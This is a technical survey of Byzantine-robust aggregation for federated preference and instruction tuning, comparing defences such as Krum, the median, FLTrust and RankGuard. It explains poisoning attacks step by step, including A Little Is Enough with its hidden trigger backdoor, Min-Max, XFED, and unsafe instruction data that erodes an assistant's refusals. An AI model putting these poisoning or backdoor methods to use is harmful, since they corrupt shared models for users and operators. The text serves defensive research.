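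No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If the zeros are the honest updates, their variance is zero, so the output must be 0 by the definition of $\kappa$. If instead the ones are honest and the $f$ attackers are among the zeros, the honest mean is $f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The output is still 0 because the rule receives the same updates, and dividing its squared error by the variance gives $f/(n-2f)$.

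The table compares the rules for 100 clients and 10 attackers, where this minimum is 0.125. Smaller values are better. The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum come from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The other bounds come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | Server's work grows with | $\kappa$ is at most |
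|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $dn^2$ | 2.6 |
| Geometric median | $dn$, plus a term for precision | 5.1 |
| Krum | $dn^2$ | 6.6 |

Bareilles and colleagues also show that Krum's true value here is at least 1.2, so Krum is worse than the trimmed mean in the worst case, and the difference is not just due to a loose upper bound. Krum's value stays near 1 even when attackers are very rare, because it selects a single client's update, which is a noisy estimate of the average of a hundred.

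These figures don't depend on $d$, which can mislead, because the definition measures the variance of honest updates over all parameters together, and that total usually grows with the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead limits the variance in any single direction to $\sigma^2$. With a Byzantine share $\epsilon$, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean then have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, while the best possible is $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For a LoRA adapter with 12,288 parameters, the difference is a factor of about 111. Some rules avoid this factor, but Karimireddy and colleagues consider the spectral ones, whose computation grows with $d^2$, infeasible for large models.

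The median handles small datasets worse than the trimmed mean does. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses $m$ clients, a fraction $\alpha$ of them Byzantine, with $s$ examples each from the same distribution. Up to constants and logarithms, the trimmed mean's error is $\alpha/\sqrt{s} + 1/\sqrt{sm}$. The median needs weaker assumptions, but its error has an additional $1/s$ term because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. With 1,000 phones, 30 pairs each and 10% attackers, the three terms are about 0.018, 0.006 and 0.033. The median's extra term is the largest, and adding phones doesn't reduce it.

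Heterogeneity also sets a floor on the error of the trained model. Let $G^2$ be a bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. When the server runs gradient descent for $T$ steps with a $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, Allouah and colleagues show that the squared gradient of the honest loss ends up no larger than

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\text{initial loss} - \text{lowest possible loss})}{T},$$

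where $L$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Longer training shrinks only the second term. A better rule can shrink the first, but no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception for models large enough to fit every client's data, since the honest gradients then all vanish at the same point. This is unlikely to rescue preference learning, because no single model can satisfy two users who make opposite choices between the same two drafts.

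### When honest clients differ

Robust rules can give bad results even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of clients who alternately hold +1 and −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1. They then trained digit classifiers with no attackers, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others and clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and centred clipping did no worse, but Krum reached only 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with those three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

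The same problem could arise when an assistant's users ask about different things. If three clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every coordinate is 0, so the model learns nothing from any of them. The mean would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which includes a third of each update.

Attackers can exploit these differences. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all Byzantine clients copy the update of one honest client, which over-represents that client. No filter can detect the attackers, since the updates they send are genuine. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and each client holding different digits, plain averaging with no defence reached 93% accuracy, compared with 79% for the geometric median, 64% for the median and 37% for Krum.

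Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the server applies the robust rule. The server shuffles the clients, splits them into buckets of $s$ clients, averages the updates within each bucket, and applies the rule to those averages. If 60 of 100 honest clients send +1 and 40 send −1, the median is +1, although the mean is 0.2. With buckets of ten, the typical bucket average is 0.2, so the median of the bucket averages is usually close to 0.2 as well.

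Bucketing divides the variance by $s$, but as with any method that merges clients, one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. With ten buckets, the median can withstand four spoiled ones, so four attackers can't drag the result arbitrarily far. Five attackers, however, have about a one-in-three chance in each round of landing in five different buckets and controlling the outcome.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, avoids this dependence on chance. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, and then applies the robust rule. If the rule alone has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. The theoretical bound improves only when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 clients, Krum's bound falls from 5.9 to about 0.6, but with ten it rises slightly, from 6.6 to 6.7.

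The experimental results look better than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, using extremely different data for each client. The table shows each rule's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Without attackers or defence, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
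| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Without mixing, Krum classified the ten digits no better than random guessing. The trimmed mean needed mixing almost as much, although it has the best theoretical coefficient of the four rules. Allouah and colleagues suspect that a worst-case analysis misses part of the benefit of mixing.

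### An honest minority looks like an attack

A rule that recovers rare digits is better because digits have correct labels. It is less clear what the server should recover from preferences. Suppose five honest users send +1 because they like warm drafts, and two honest users send −1 because they like curt ones. The mean is 0.43, which slightly favours warmth. The median, the geometric median, Krum's choice and the trimmed mean with $f=2$ are all +1, the same result as if the two users had not taken part.

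Mixing doesn't restore the influence of the two −1s. With $n-f=5$, it averages each +1 with the other four, which leaves it at 1, and each −1 with the other −1 and three +1s, which gives 0.2. The median of the seven mixed values is still 1. A server that expects two attackers among seven clients can't use bucketing either, because it can't safely merge any of the clients' updates.

This follows from the definition of robustness. If $n-f$ updates agree exactly, every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule must return their common value, whoever the other $f$ clients are. When the minority is larger than $f$, the result depends on the rule. With the 60 and 40 users above and $f=10$, the trimmed mean is 0.25 and mixing followed by the median gives 0.33, both near the true mean of 0.2, while Krum and the plain median still return +1. The value of $f$ is usually presented as a guess at the number of attackers,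 but in preference learning it also sets how large a group of dissenters the server may ignore.

Attackers can exploit a close split between users' preferences. Bareilles and colleagues prove their lower bound for Krum with two camps of nearly equal size, which can easily be read as two sides of a vote. Suppose 49 honest users want warm drafts, 41 want curt ones, and 10 attackers join the curt side. Krum and the median then return the curt preference, 51 to 49, even though most honest users want warm drafts. The mean would have stayed near the middle of the two preferences.

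The example with seven users also shows why no rule that uses only the updates can separate poisoning from genuine disagreement, the problem that Jiang and colleagues raised. The correct answer is 0.43 if the two clients at −1 are honest and 1 if they are attackers. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 0.29 in one of them. Norm clipping gives 0.43, which represents an honest minority but also lets attackers shift the result. The median gives 1 and disregards the two clients whether or not they are honest.

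Jiang and colleagues suggest three ways to bring in outside information, but their experiments included no attackers, so all three are untested.

Their first idea is to have the server compare each update with those from a small set of trusted "anchor" clients, and reject any that point too far away from the anchors' updates or are much longer. The length check doesn't help in the example, because +1 and −1 are equally long. If all the anchors like warm drafts, the direction check removes the two dissenters, whether or not they are honest. If the anchors include both tastes, the check accepts both directions, including −1 updates from attackers. The anchors do help against updates that no honest user would send, such as one that makes the assistant worse at everything.

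The second idea is to check how an update changes the model's ranking of replies to a fixed list of safe prompts. This could catch an update that makes the assistant prefer dangerous medical advice, if the list covers that advice. It would miss a preference for one brand of painkiller unless the list included prompts about painkillers, and it would miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase because the phrase would not be on the list. The server would also have to run a separate copy of the model for every client it checks.

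The third idea counts clients as honest if their preferences lie within a certain Wasserstein distance of a shared starting distribution. The server would treat everyone else as an attacker. To find the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, consider every way of moving probability to turn one into the other, and take the smallest total of probability moved times distance. For a single choice between warm and curt drafts, it is the difference between the two distributions' probabilities of choosing warm. If the starting distribution has 70% warm choices and the radius is 0.3, users who choose warm drafts between 40% and 100% of the time count as honest. The server would therefore exclude a user who always picks the curt draft but keep an attacker who claims to pick warm drafts 40% of the time. Much like clipping, this limits each attacker's influence. But the server never sees the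 choices, so it would have to infer these probabilities from updates, and Jiang and colleagues do not say how.

### Trusted data and learned weights

FLTrust, a rule from 2021, uses trusted examples in place of trusted clients. The server trains on a small dataset of its own in every round and obtains a reference update $r$. It gives client $i$ the trust score

$$\tau_i = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\langle u_i, r\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}\Big),$$

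which is 1 for an update in the same direction as $r$ and 0 for one at a right angle or beyond. It then rescales every update to the length of $r$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights. Because the score doesn't depend on the other clients, attackers gain nothing by outnumbering the honest ones, as long as the reference is good.

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, distinguish FLTrust from other rules by its need for a public dataset at the server. In preference learning, this dataset also determines whose preferences count. If its pairs favour warm drafts even slightly, $r$ is positive, and both users at −1 in the one-parameter example get a trust score of zero. A real update has thousands of parameters, so a dissenter who agrees with the reference on most subjects would keep some weight.

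Parsa and colleagues let the server learn the weights instead. Their system, FedLAW, minimises $\sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$ over both the model $\theta$ and the weights $w$, where $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a limit $t$, and at most $s$ may differ from zero. One round has three steps:

1. The server sends out the model, and the clients return their gradients.
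2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the trial model. The clients report their losses and gradients on it.
3. The server shifts weight towards clients for whom this kind of step works well, keeps the $s$ largest weights, sets the others to zero, and takes the real step with the new weights.

With 200 simulated clients, 40% of them malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset when attackers swapped labels, compared with 62.2% for the best competing rule. When attackers reversed their gradients and clients' data differed more, the figures were 59.4% and 56.2%. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

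Parsa and colleagues designed FedLAW for hospitals or banks that take part in every round, and most phones would take part too rarely for the server to learn their weights. FedLAW also treats a minority much as the median does. When all clients start with similar losses, a small step lowers the weighted loss most if the weighted gradient $\sum_i w_i \nabla f_i$ is longest. With seven users, $s=5$ and equal weights, the five who like warm drafts give a length of 1, and replacing one of them with a dissenter reduces it to 0.6. FedLAW would therefore give the two dissenters zero weight.

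### Letting each user's clicks decide

The server has to choose between the majority and the minority only because it builds one model for everyone. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes RankGuard, a search system with no server, in which each device decides which updates to accept. RankGuard learns from clicks, which are a form of preference data because a user who clicks the third result after seeing the first two has preferred it to both.

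Each device trains its own ranking model on its user's clicks and sends it to a few random others, 7 out of 100 in the tests. A device that receives a model replays its user's past searches on both the new model and its own. For each search it computes how much better the new model explains the clicks, giving less weight to clicks that the order of the results made likely anyway. From the average improvement $\bar X$, its standard deviation $s_X$ and the number of searches $|Q|$ it computes

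$$t = \frac{\sqrt{|Q|}\,\bar X}{s_X}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(4t),$$

and its new model is $(1-\alpha)$ times the old one plus $\alpha$ times the received one. After 100 searches, an average improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation gives $t=1$ and $\alpha=0.98$, so the received model almost replaces the old one. An equal deterioration gives $\alpha=0.02$. Gregoriadis and colleagues write that $\alpha$ stays near 0 when the evidence is weak, but by their formula it is 0.5 when there is no evidence either way. New users are therefore quite exposed.

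The tests used simulated clicks on public search datasets, with 20 attackers among 100 devices. Some attackers clicked irrelevant results, some sent slightly shifted models that stayed within the spread of the honest ones, and some sent an honest training step reversed and made ten times larger. The table gives ranking quality on one dataset after 30,000 searches, where 1 is perfect. Devices that never exchanged models scored 0.326, and devices that knew exactly whom to trust scored 0.415.

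| Defence | False clicks | Small shifts | Reversed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| FLTrust, adapted | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |

Users with the trimmed mean would have been better off not collaborating when the attack was small shifts or reversed steps. The adapted FLTrust, in which each device computes the reference update from its own clicks, is the closest thing so far to a test of the trusted-reference idea on preference data. It did well against two of the attacks and fell slightly below working alone against the third. RankGuard is also much faster than FLTrust, taking 0.13 seconds rather than 8 to check a model with a history of 1,000 searches. However, on another dataset with very noisy clicks, RankGuard scored 0.303 against false clicks, while the trimmed mean scored 0.418.

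Gregoriadis and colleagues then designed an attack on RankGuard. The attacker knows the victim's model and entire search history, and looks for a model that passes the check but points in a harmful direction. The attack reduced ranking quality below what devices achieved alone. The fix was to check each received model on a random 20% of the history, so the attacker can't calculate in advance whether it will pass. Quality recovered to above 0.4, but only after users had accumulated about 80 to 150 searches.

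In principle this design protects users with minority tastes, since a device whose user likes curt drafts would accept models that predict curt choices. The experiments don't show this, because all the simulated users clicked according to the same relevance labels and so had no real differences in taste. The ranking models were also tiny, and most had just one weight per feature, with at most 700 features. A phone running an assistant would have to run two language models over its user's history for each update it received.

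All the attacks were meant to make rankings worse in general. A targeted attack could use the same gap as with private adapters. A model that promotes one brand of painkiller only in searches the user has never made would pass the check, whichever part of the user's history the device tests.

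## A Little Is Enough: attacks that stay within the honest spread

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all rely on harmful updates looking unusual. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a harmful update can look ordinary. In its attack, all the attackers sent the same update, which differed from the honest average by a small amount in every parameter. The robust rules let it through, and the model got worse.

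The attackers first need to know what honest updates look like. They can estimate this without spying on other clients, because each compromised device still holds its owner's real data. They compute the honest updates their own devices would have sent, then take the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of those updates for each parameter $j$. If their devices are a fair sample, these figures are close to the ones for all clients. Every attacker then sends $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, with the same small $z$.

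### How large the shift can be

Suppose there are 50 clients, 12 of them attackers, and the server takes the median. A majority is 26, so the attackers need 14 honest clients whose values lie even further out on the same side. The median then lies at the attackers' value or beyond it. Since 38 clients are honest, 24 of them can be on the near side, which gives

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{38-14}{38} = \frac{24}{38} \approx 0.63, \qquad z \approx 0.34,$$

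where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The attackers can therefore shift each parameter by about a third of a standard deviation. With 24 attackers they would need only two honest clients further out, and the shift would rise to about 1.43.

The formula in the first version of the paper divides by all 50 clients instead of the 38 honest ones, which gives 36/50 and a shift of 0.58. That shift is too large, because only about 11 honest clients would lie beyond it and the attackers would fall short of a majority. A reviewer's formula, in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published when it accepted the paper, divides by only the honest clients, and later work uses that form.

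A larger shift would gain the attackers very little against the median. If all 12 sent +1,000, the median would land about 0.4 standard deviations from the honest mean. The small shift also gets past rules that measure distances, so the attackers can send the same update without knowing which rule the server uses.

### Why many parameters and differing users help

Krum is easy to fool this way when the model has many parameters. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates both deviate from the mean, so the squared distance between them is about $2d\sigma^2$. The squared distance from an honest update to the attackers' update is $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$, or about $1.11\,d\sigma^2$, so the attackers' update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another.

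With 50 clients and $f=12$, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the 36 nearest others. An attacker's update has 11 identical copies at distance zero and 25 honest neighbours, so it scores about 28 in units of $d\sigma^2$. An honest update scores about 61, so Krum picks the attackers' lower-scoring update. Krum would also pick the update of a single attacker, which would score about 40, compared with about 71 for an honest update.

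The shift is small in each parameter but large in total. For a LoRA adapter with 12,288 parameters, its length is $0.34\sigma\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or about $37\sigma$. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, had already warned that in high dimension an attacker can do harm even when a proof guarantees that training converges. Their attack instead puts the whole deviation into one parameter. An honest update to this adapter typically lies about $111\sigma$ from the mean, so an attacker could move a single parameter by that much and be no further from the mean than a typical honest update. The paper's defense, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of each parameter. This removes a huge change to one parameter but lets through small changes to every parameter.

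The honest spread also includes real differences between users. The abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* gives high variance between the clients' gradients as the condition for the attack. Suppose the honest updates to one parameter average +0.1. If users largely agree and the standard deviation is 0.1, a shift of 0.34 standard deviations against the trend leaves +0.066, and the model still improves. If tastes differ and the standard deviation is 1, the same shift gives −0.24, and the model moves in the wrong direction even though no client has sent an unusual value.

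### How small shifts add up

Honest errors partly cancel from one round to the next, but the attackers push in the same direction every time. The average of 38 honest updates has a random error of about $0.16\sigma$ per round, which grows to about $1.6\sigma$ over 100 rounds. A steady shift of $0.34\sigma$ per round adds up to $34\sigma$ over the same 100 rounds.

In practice the model doesn't drift that far, because honest updates pull it back harder as it moves away from what users want. It settles where the average honest update cancels the attackers' shift. The attack therefore does little at the start of training, when honest updates are large and agree on the direction. It mainly prevents later improvements, for which the average honest update is smaller than about a third of the spread between users. An assistant's users probably agree that a reply should be grammatical and answer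 the question, so the attack is more likely to affect finer matters of taste.

### What the 2019 tests found

Baruch and colleagues trained two image classifiers with 51 clients, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photos (CIFAR-10). They used shifts of 1.5 standard deviations for the digits and 1 for the photos, both larger than either formula gives for 12 attackers.

Without an attack, the photo classifier reached 59.6% accuracy. With about 20% attackers, Krum lost 66% of that accuracy, Bulyan 52% and the trimmed mean 45%. Krum's result was about as bad as when Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's update, which fits with Krum choosing the attackers' update in most rounds. Even with 5% attackers, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

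Plain averaging lost the least, 28%. It includes every honest update in full, so if 24% of clients shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. But the server can't go back to plain averaging, because a single client can control the mean by sending a huge update. Baruch and colleagues also point out that attackers who don't know the server's aggregation rule could have one client send a huge update, in case the server averages, and have the rest send the small shift.

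Attackers can also hide a backdoor within the honest spread. They start from the mean, train the model on the backdoor while penalising distance from the mean, and then clip each parameter to within $z$ standard deviations of the mean. With 12 of 51 clients and $z=0.2$, they trained the digit classifier to label any image with a bright square in the corner as "0". Under Krum and the trimmed mean, this worked on every test image, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. On the photos, it worked 95% of the time under Krum and 81% under the trimmed mean, but ordinary accuracy fell by 7 and 4 points, respectively. An attacker who wants to promote a product would care more about planting a backdoor than about lowering accuracy.

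The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea but found the experiments small, and one asked whether the 12 attackers had used other clients' data after all. Another reviewer mentioned DRACO, a defence that makes no assumption about how the attackers behave. In DRACO, several machines compute the same gradient so the server can compare their results. That works in a data centre, but a user's choices are only on their phone, and another device would need to receive them to repeat the calculation.

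### Attacks that use more knowledge

Later attackers looked for the most harmful update that a server would still accept. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes the main designs.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020) introduced inner-product manipulation. A training step reduces the loss only if it points broadly the same way as the honest average $g$, so that their inner product is positive. Robust rules instead guarantee that their output is not too far from $g$. Suppose $g$ is short compared with the spread of honest updates, as it is late in training. The vector $-0.1g$ is then only $1.1\lVert g\rVert$ from $g$, well within the spread, but a step along it makes the model worse. The attackers therefore all send a small negative multiple of $g$. In the original design they know the honest updates, though they could presumably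 estimate $g$ from their own devices, as Baruch's attackers do.

Fang, Cao and colleagues tailored their 2020 attack to the server's aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attackers estimate which way each parameter is moving and craft a model that moves the other way by a step $\lambda$. They then run the rule themselves and search for a $\lambda$ at which Krum still picks the crafted model. If the search fails, they add more crafted copies so that the model has closer neighbours. The attackers must know or guess the rule, and they must pool their data and updates.

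Their attack on the trimmed mean sends values three to four standard deviations out. The server drops these values, but they still bias the result. With the 50 clients above, the server drops the 12 attackers' values at the top and, to balance them, the 12 lowest honest values. The 26 values that remain are the highest honest ones, and for normally distributed updates their average is about $0.52\sigma$ too high. The subtle shift of $0.34\sigma$ would move the trimmed mean by only about $0.16\sigma$, so attackers who know that the server uses this rule do better by sending extreme values.

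*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes two attacks that work without knowing the aggregation rule. Min-Max starts from the honest average and moves as far as it can in a harmful direction while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. Attackers need the honest updates, or good estimates of them, to calculate these limits. In the many-parameter example, the Min-Max limit is roughly $1+z^2 \le 2$, so attackers can shift every parameter by about one standard deviation. This is three times the shift the median argument allows, and the same size Baruch and colleagues used on the photos.

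### Momentum, and devices that appear once

All of these attacks stay within the honest spread, so one defense is to shrink that spread, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). According to Zhang and colleagues, Karimireddy et al. argue that a rule must use information from earlier rounds to withstand attackers who push in the same direction every round.

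In their method each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients, in place of the latest gradient:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t.$$

If the noise in successive gradients is independent, the standard deviation of $m_t$ falls to $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ times that of a single gradient. For $\beta=0.9$ this is about 0.23, so a shift of $0.34\sigma$ shrinks to about $0.08\sigma$. The server then applies centred clipping around the previous round's result.

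The calculation assumes that each client has taken part in many recent rounds. With $\beta=0.9$, the average mainly covers the last ten or twenty gradients. A phone that appears once has only one gradient to send, so its update is as noisy as it would be without momentum. If the server picks 1% of phones each round, a phone returns after 100 rounds on average, and by then its stored momentum comes from an outdated model. Momentum also averages out only the noise within one device, so two users who consistently want different drafts would still send different updates after a thousand rounds.

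The server can keep some of the history itself. Centred clipping needs only the previous round's result, so it can work with phones that never return, although a steady attack also shifts that result, which is the centre for the next round of clipping. Other defences keep a record for each client. FoolsGold, for example, adds up each client's past updates and gives less weight to clients whose totals are too similar, since fake identities tend to behave alike. The server has to recognise returning devices to do this, which reduces their privacy. A phone that appears once has no record to check, and an attacker could keep registering new phones.

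### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings, all with image classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Clients held similar mixes of images in half the settings and different mixes in the other half. The table gives average accuracy on MNIST across the defences when clients took one training step per round.

| Attack | Similar clients | Differing clients |
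|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Reversed updates | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 67.6% | 45.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% |

The three attacks that stay within the honest spread lowered performance by less than ten points when clients were similar, but they were the most damaging of all the attacks when clients differed. The theory predicts this result, which is a problem for preference learning because clients naturally differ.

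The subtle attacks were less reliable on CIFAR-10. A Little Is Enough lowered average accuracy there only from 71.2% to 70.1%, whereas random noise lowered it to 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues blame the small shift the formula gives and say attackers would have to tune it by hand. The small shift may also explain why the 2019 results differed, since Baruch and colleagues had used a full standard deviation. Crude attacks did well on average partly because several of the 17 defences are weak against large updates.

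The defences did badly when clients differed. On MNIST with one step per round, the plain mean, which has no defence, averaged 47.0% accuracy across the eight model poisoning attacks. Krum (45.5%) and the trimmed mean (39.8%) did worse, and the median did slightly better (52.3%). Centred clipping, which uses the previous round's result, didn't help here (46.8%), but it did when clients trained for longer between rounds, reaching 62.4% against 56.5% for the plain mean.

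FLTrust, which relies on the server's own trusted data, did best at 88.3%. FoolsGold also stayed high at 81.1%, but when clients trained for longer between rounds, it fell to 41.5% while FLTrust rose to 90.8%. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLTrust's by about 1%. But the server's trusted images came from the same distribution as the clients', which would be hard to arrange for preferences.

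### Attackers who never talk to each other

Most of these attacks require the attackers to agree on one update in every round. If 20% of a million phones were compromised, the attackers would have to coordinate 200,000 devices without anyone noticing. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) showed that attackers don't need this coordination. The same malware runs on every compromised phone, but each phone works alone and has access only to its own data and the models the server has sent it.

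The phone first computes its honest update $\phi$. It then subtracts a vector of length $\mu$ that points the same way:

$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}.$$

To choose $\mu$ without seeing other clients' updates, the phone measures how much the shared model changed in each of the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. This assumes that the changes the server recently accepted indicate how much variation it will accept again.

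Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on four image datasets, one of shopping records and one of motion readings from phones, with 20% of clients malicious unless stated otherwise. The table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST with 100 clients, in percentage points, from an initial 93 to 95%. FLAME groups updates by direction, drops the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. SignGuard groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries and keeps the largest group.

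| Defence | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5.0 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| Median | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 5.3 | 25.2 | not tested | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 11.3 | 34.1 | not tested | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | not tested | 7.4 |

The newer filters failed almost completely, while the older rules lost 12 to 15 points. Mouri and colleagues explain that the filters average everything they don't reject as an outlier, whereas the median and the trimmed mean still discard some of the poisoned values for each parameter. On the trimmed mean, the tailored attack did three times as much damage as A Little Is Enough, the same ratio as in the calculation for 50 clients.

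The results were worse when Mouri and colleagues simulated a large population of phones. On the shopping records, with 100 clients that took part in every round, Multi-Krum lost 17.5 points under XFED and the trimmed mean lost 43.4. With 10,000 clients and the server picking 100 at random each round, the losses were 40.2 and 61.0 points, from about 74%. Random selection is probably part of the reason. If 20% of clients are malicious, a sample of 100 contains more than 20 attackers in about 44% of rounds, so a rule set to tolerate 20 often faces more. Mouri and colleagues still recommend Multi-Krum when the server has no trusted data and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious, but their 10,000-client test suggests that this leaves little margin.

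XFED might also be harder to carry out on real phones, because it relies on the server sending every new model to all clients. A phone that receives models only when the server picks it may get one in 100, and the change between one model it receives and the next would probably overstate how much one round's updates vary. Rare participation would then hurt this attack as well as the momentum defence.

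FLTrust again held up best, losing 2.9 points in the phone-like test. Its trusted set had 100 examples, spread evenly over the classes. When Mouri and colleagues drew 90% of the examples from one class, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the loss from XFED roughly doubled to 17.1 points.

### When most clients are hostile

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data differently and reports good results with up to 90% of clients malicious. The server gives every client the same few clean examples and requires the client to train on them along with its own data. An honest model should then be confident on those examples, whereas poisoning tends to disturb that confidence. The server runs each client's model on the examples and compares its answers with those of a reference model. It then decides whether to accept the client using a small classifier,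 trained in advance on simulated honest and poisoned models.

The tests used 30 clients and three image datasets, with seven kinds of attack at once and very different data on each client. With 27 malicious clients, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST and FLTrust reached 27.4%, compared with 97.3% for plain averaging without attackers. However, both defences had a trusted set of 0.01% of the data, which for MNIST is about seven images, fewer than the number of digits to recognise. Mouri and colleagues had given FLTrust 100 examples, so its poor score here may be due more to the size of the set than to the method.

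One of the seven attacks is named after Baruch and colleagues' paper, but it adds random noise to each malicious client's parameters. The original attack shifts all the malicious updates in the same direction, so the shifts accumulate. FedGuard's result therefore doesn't show that it can stop A Little Is Enough. The server also trained its classifier on simulations of known attacks, and Jiang, Shen and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who designs an update to pass the check. Such an attacker could train honestly on the clean examples, which every client receives, and poison the model only on other subjects, such as one brand of painkiller.

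## Poisoned instruction tuning: a few clients change how an assistant behaves

Attackers may be able to compromise a language model by poisoning training data, without crafting an update themselves. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) poisoned the data with examples in which an assistant complies with dangerous requests. The shared model learned to comply too, and robust aggregation rules did little to prevent it.

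The experiments used instruction tuning, where each example has one answer to imitate and, unlike in preference learning, no rejected answer. The starting model was Llama2-7B without the safety training of its chat version, so it had to learn from the honest clients when to refuse. Seven of the ten clients were honest and trained on recorded chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three malicious clients used unsafe examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or examples generated by another language model. Each client had 500 examples and trained a LoRA adapter. Training ran for 100 rounds, with three clients picked at random for each round.

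Ye and colleagues then gave the model a standard list of harmful requests and measured the share of safe replies in two ways. One test searches the reply for typical refusal phrases, and the other uses a language model to judge the reply together with the request. The table gives both rates for two of the four combinations of data. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates furthest along it. Residual gives less weight to parameter values far from a line fitted through all the clients' values.

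| Aggregation rule | LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails: phrases | Judge | WildChat and generated data: phrases | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 43.3% |
| Plain mean | 49.8% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Median | 48.7% | 23.9% | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Krum | 55.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% | 7.9% |
| DnC | 56.0% | 25.4% | 45.6% | 9.0% |
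| FoolsGold | 46.9% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| Residual | 47.5% | 23.7% | 31.5% | 6.2% |

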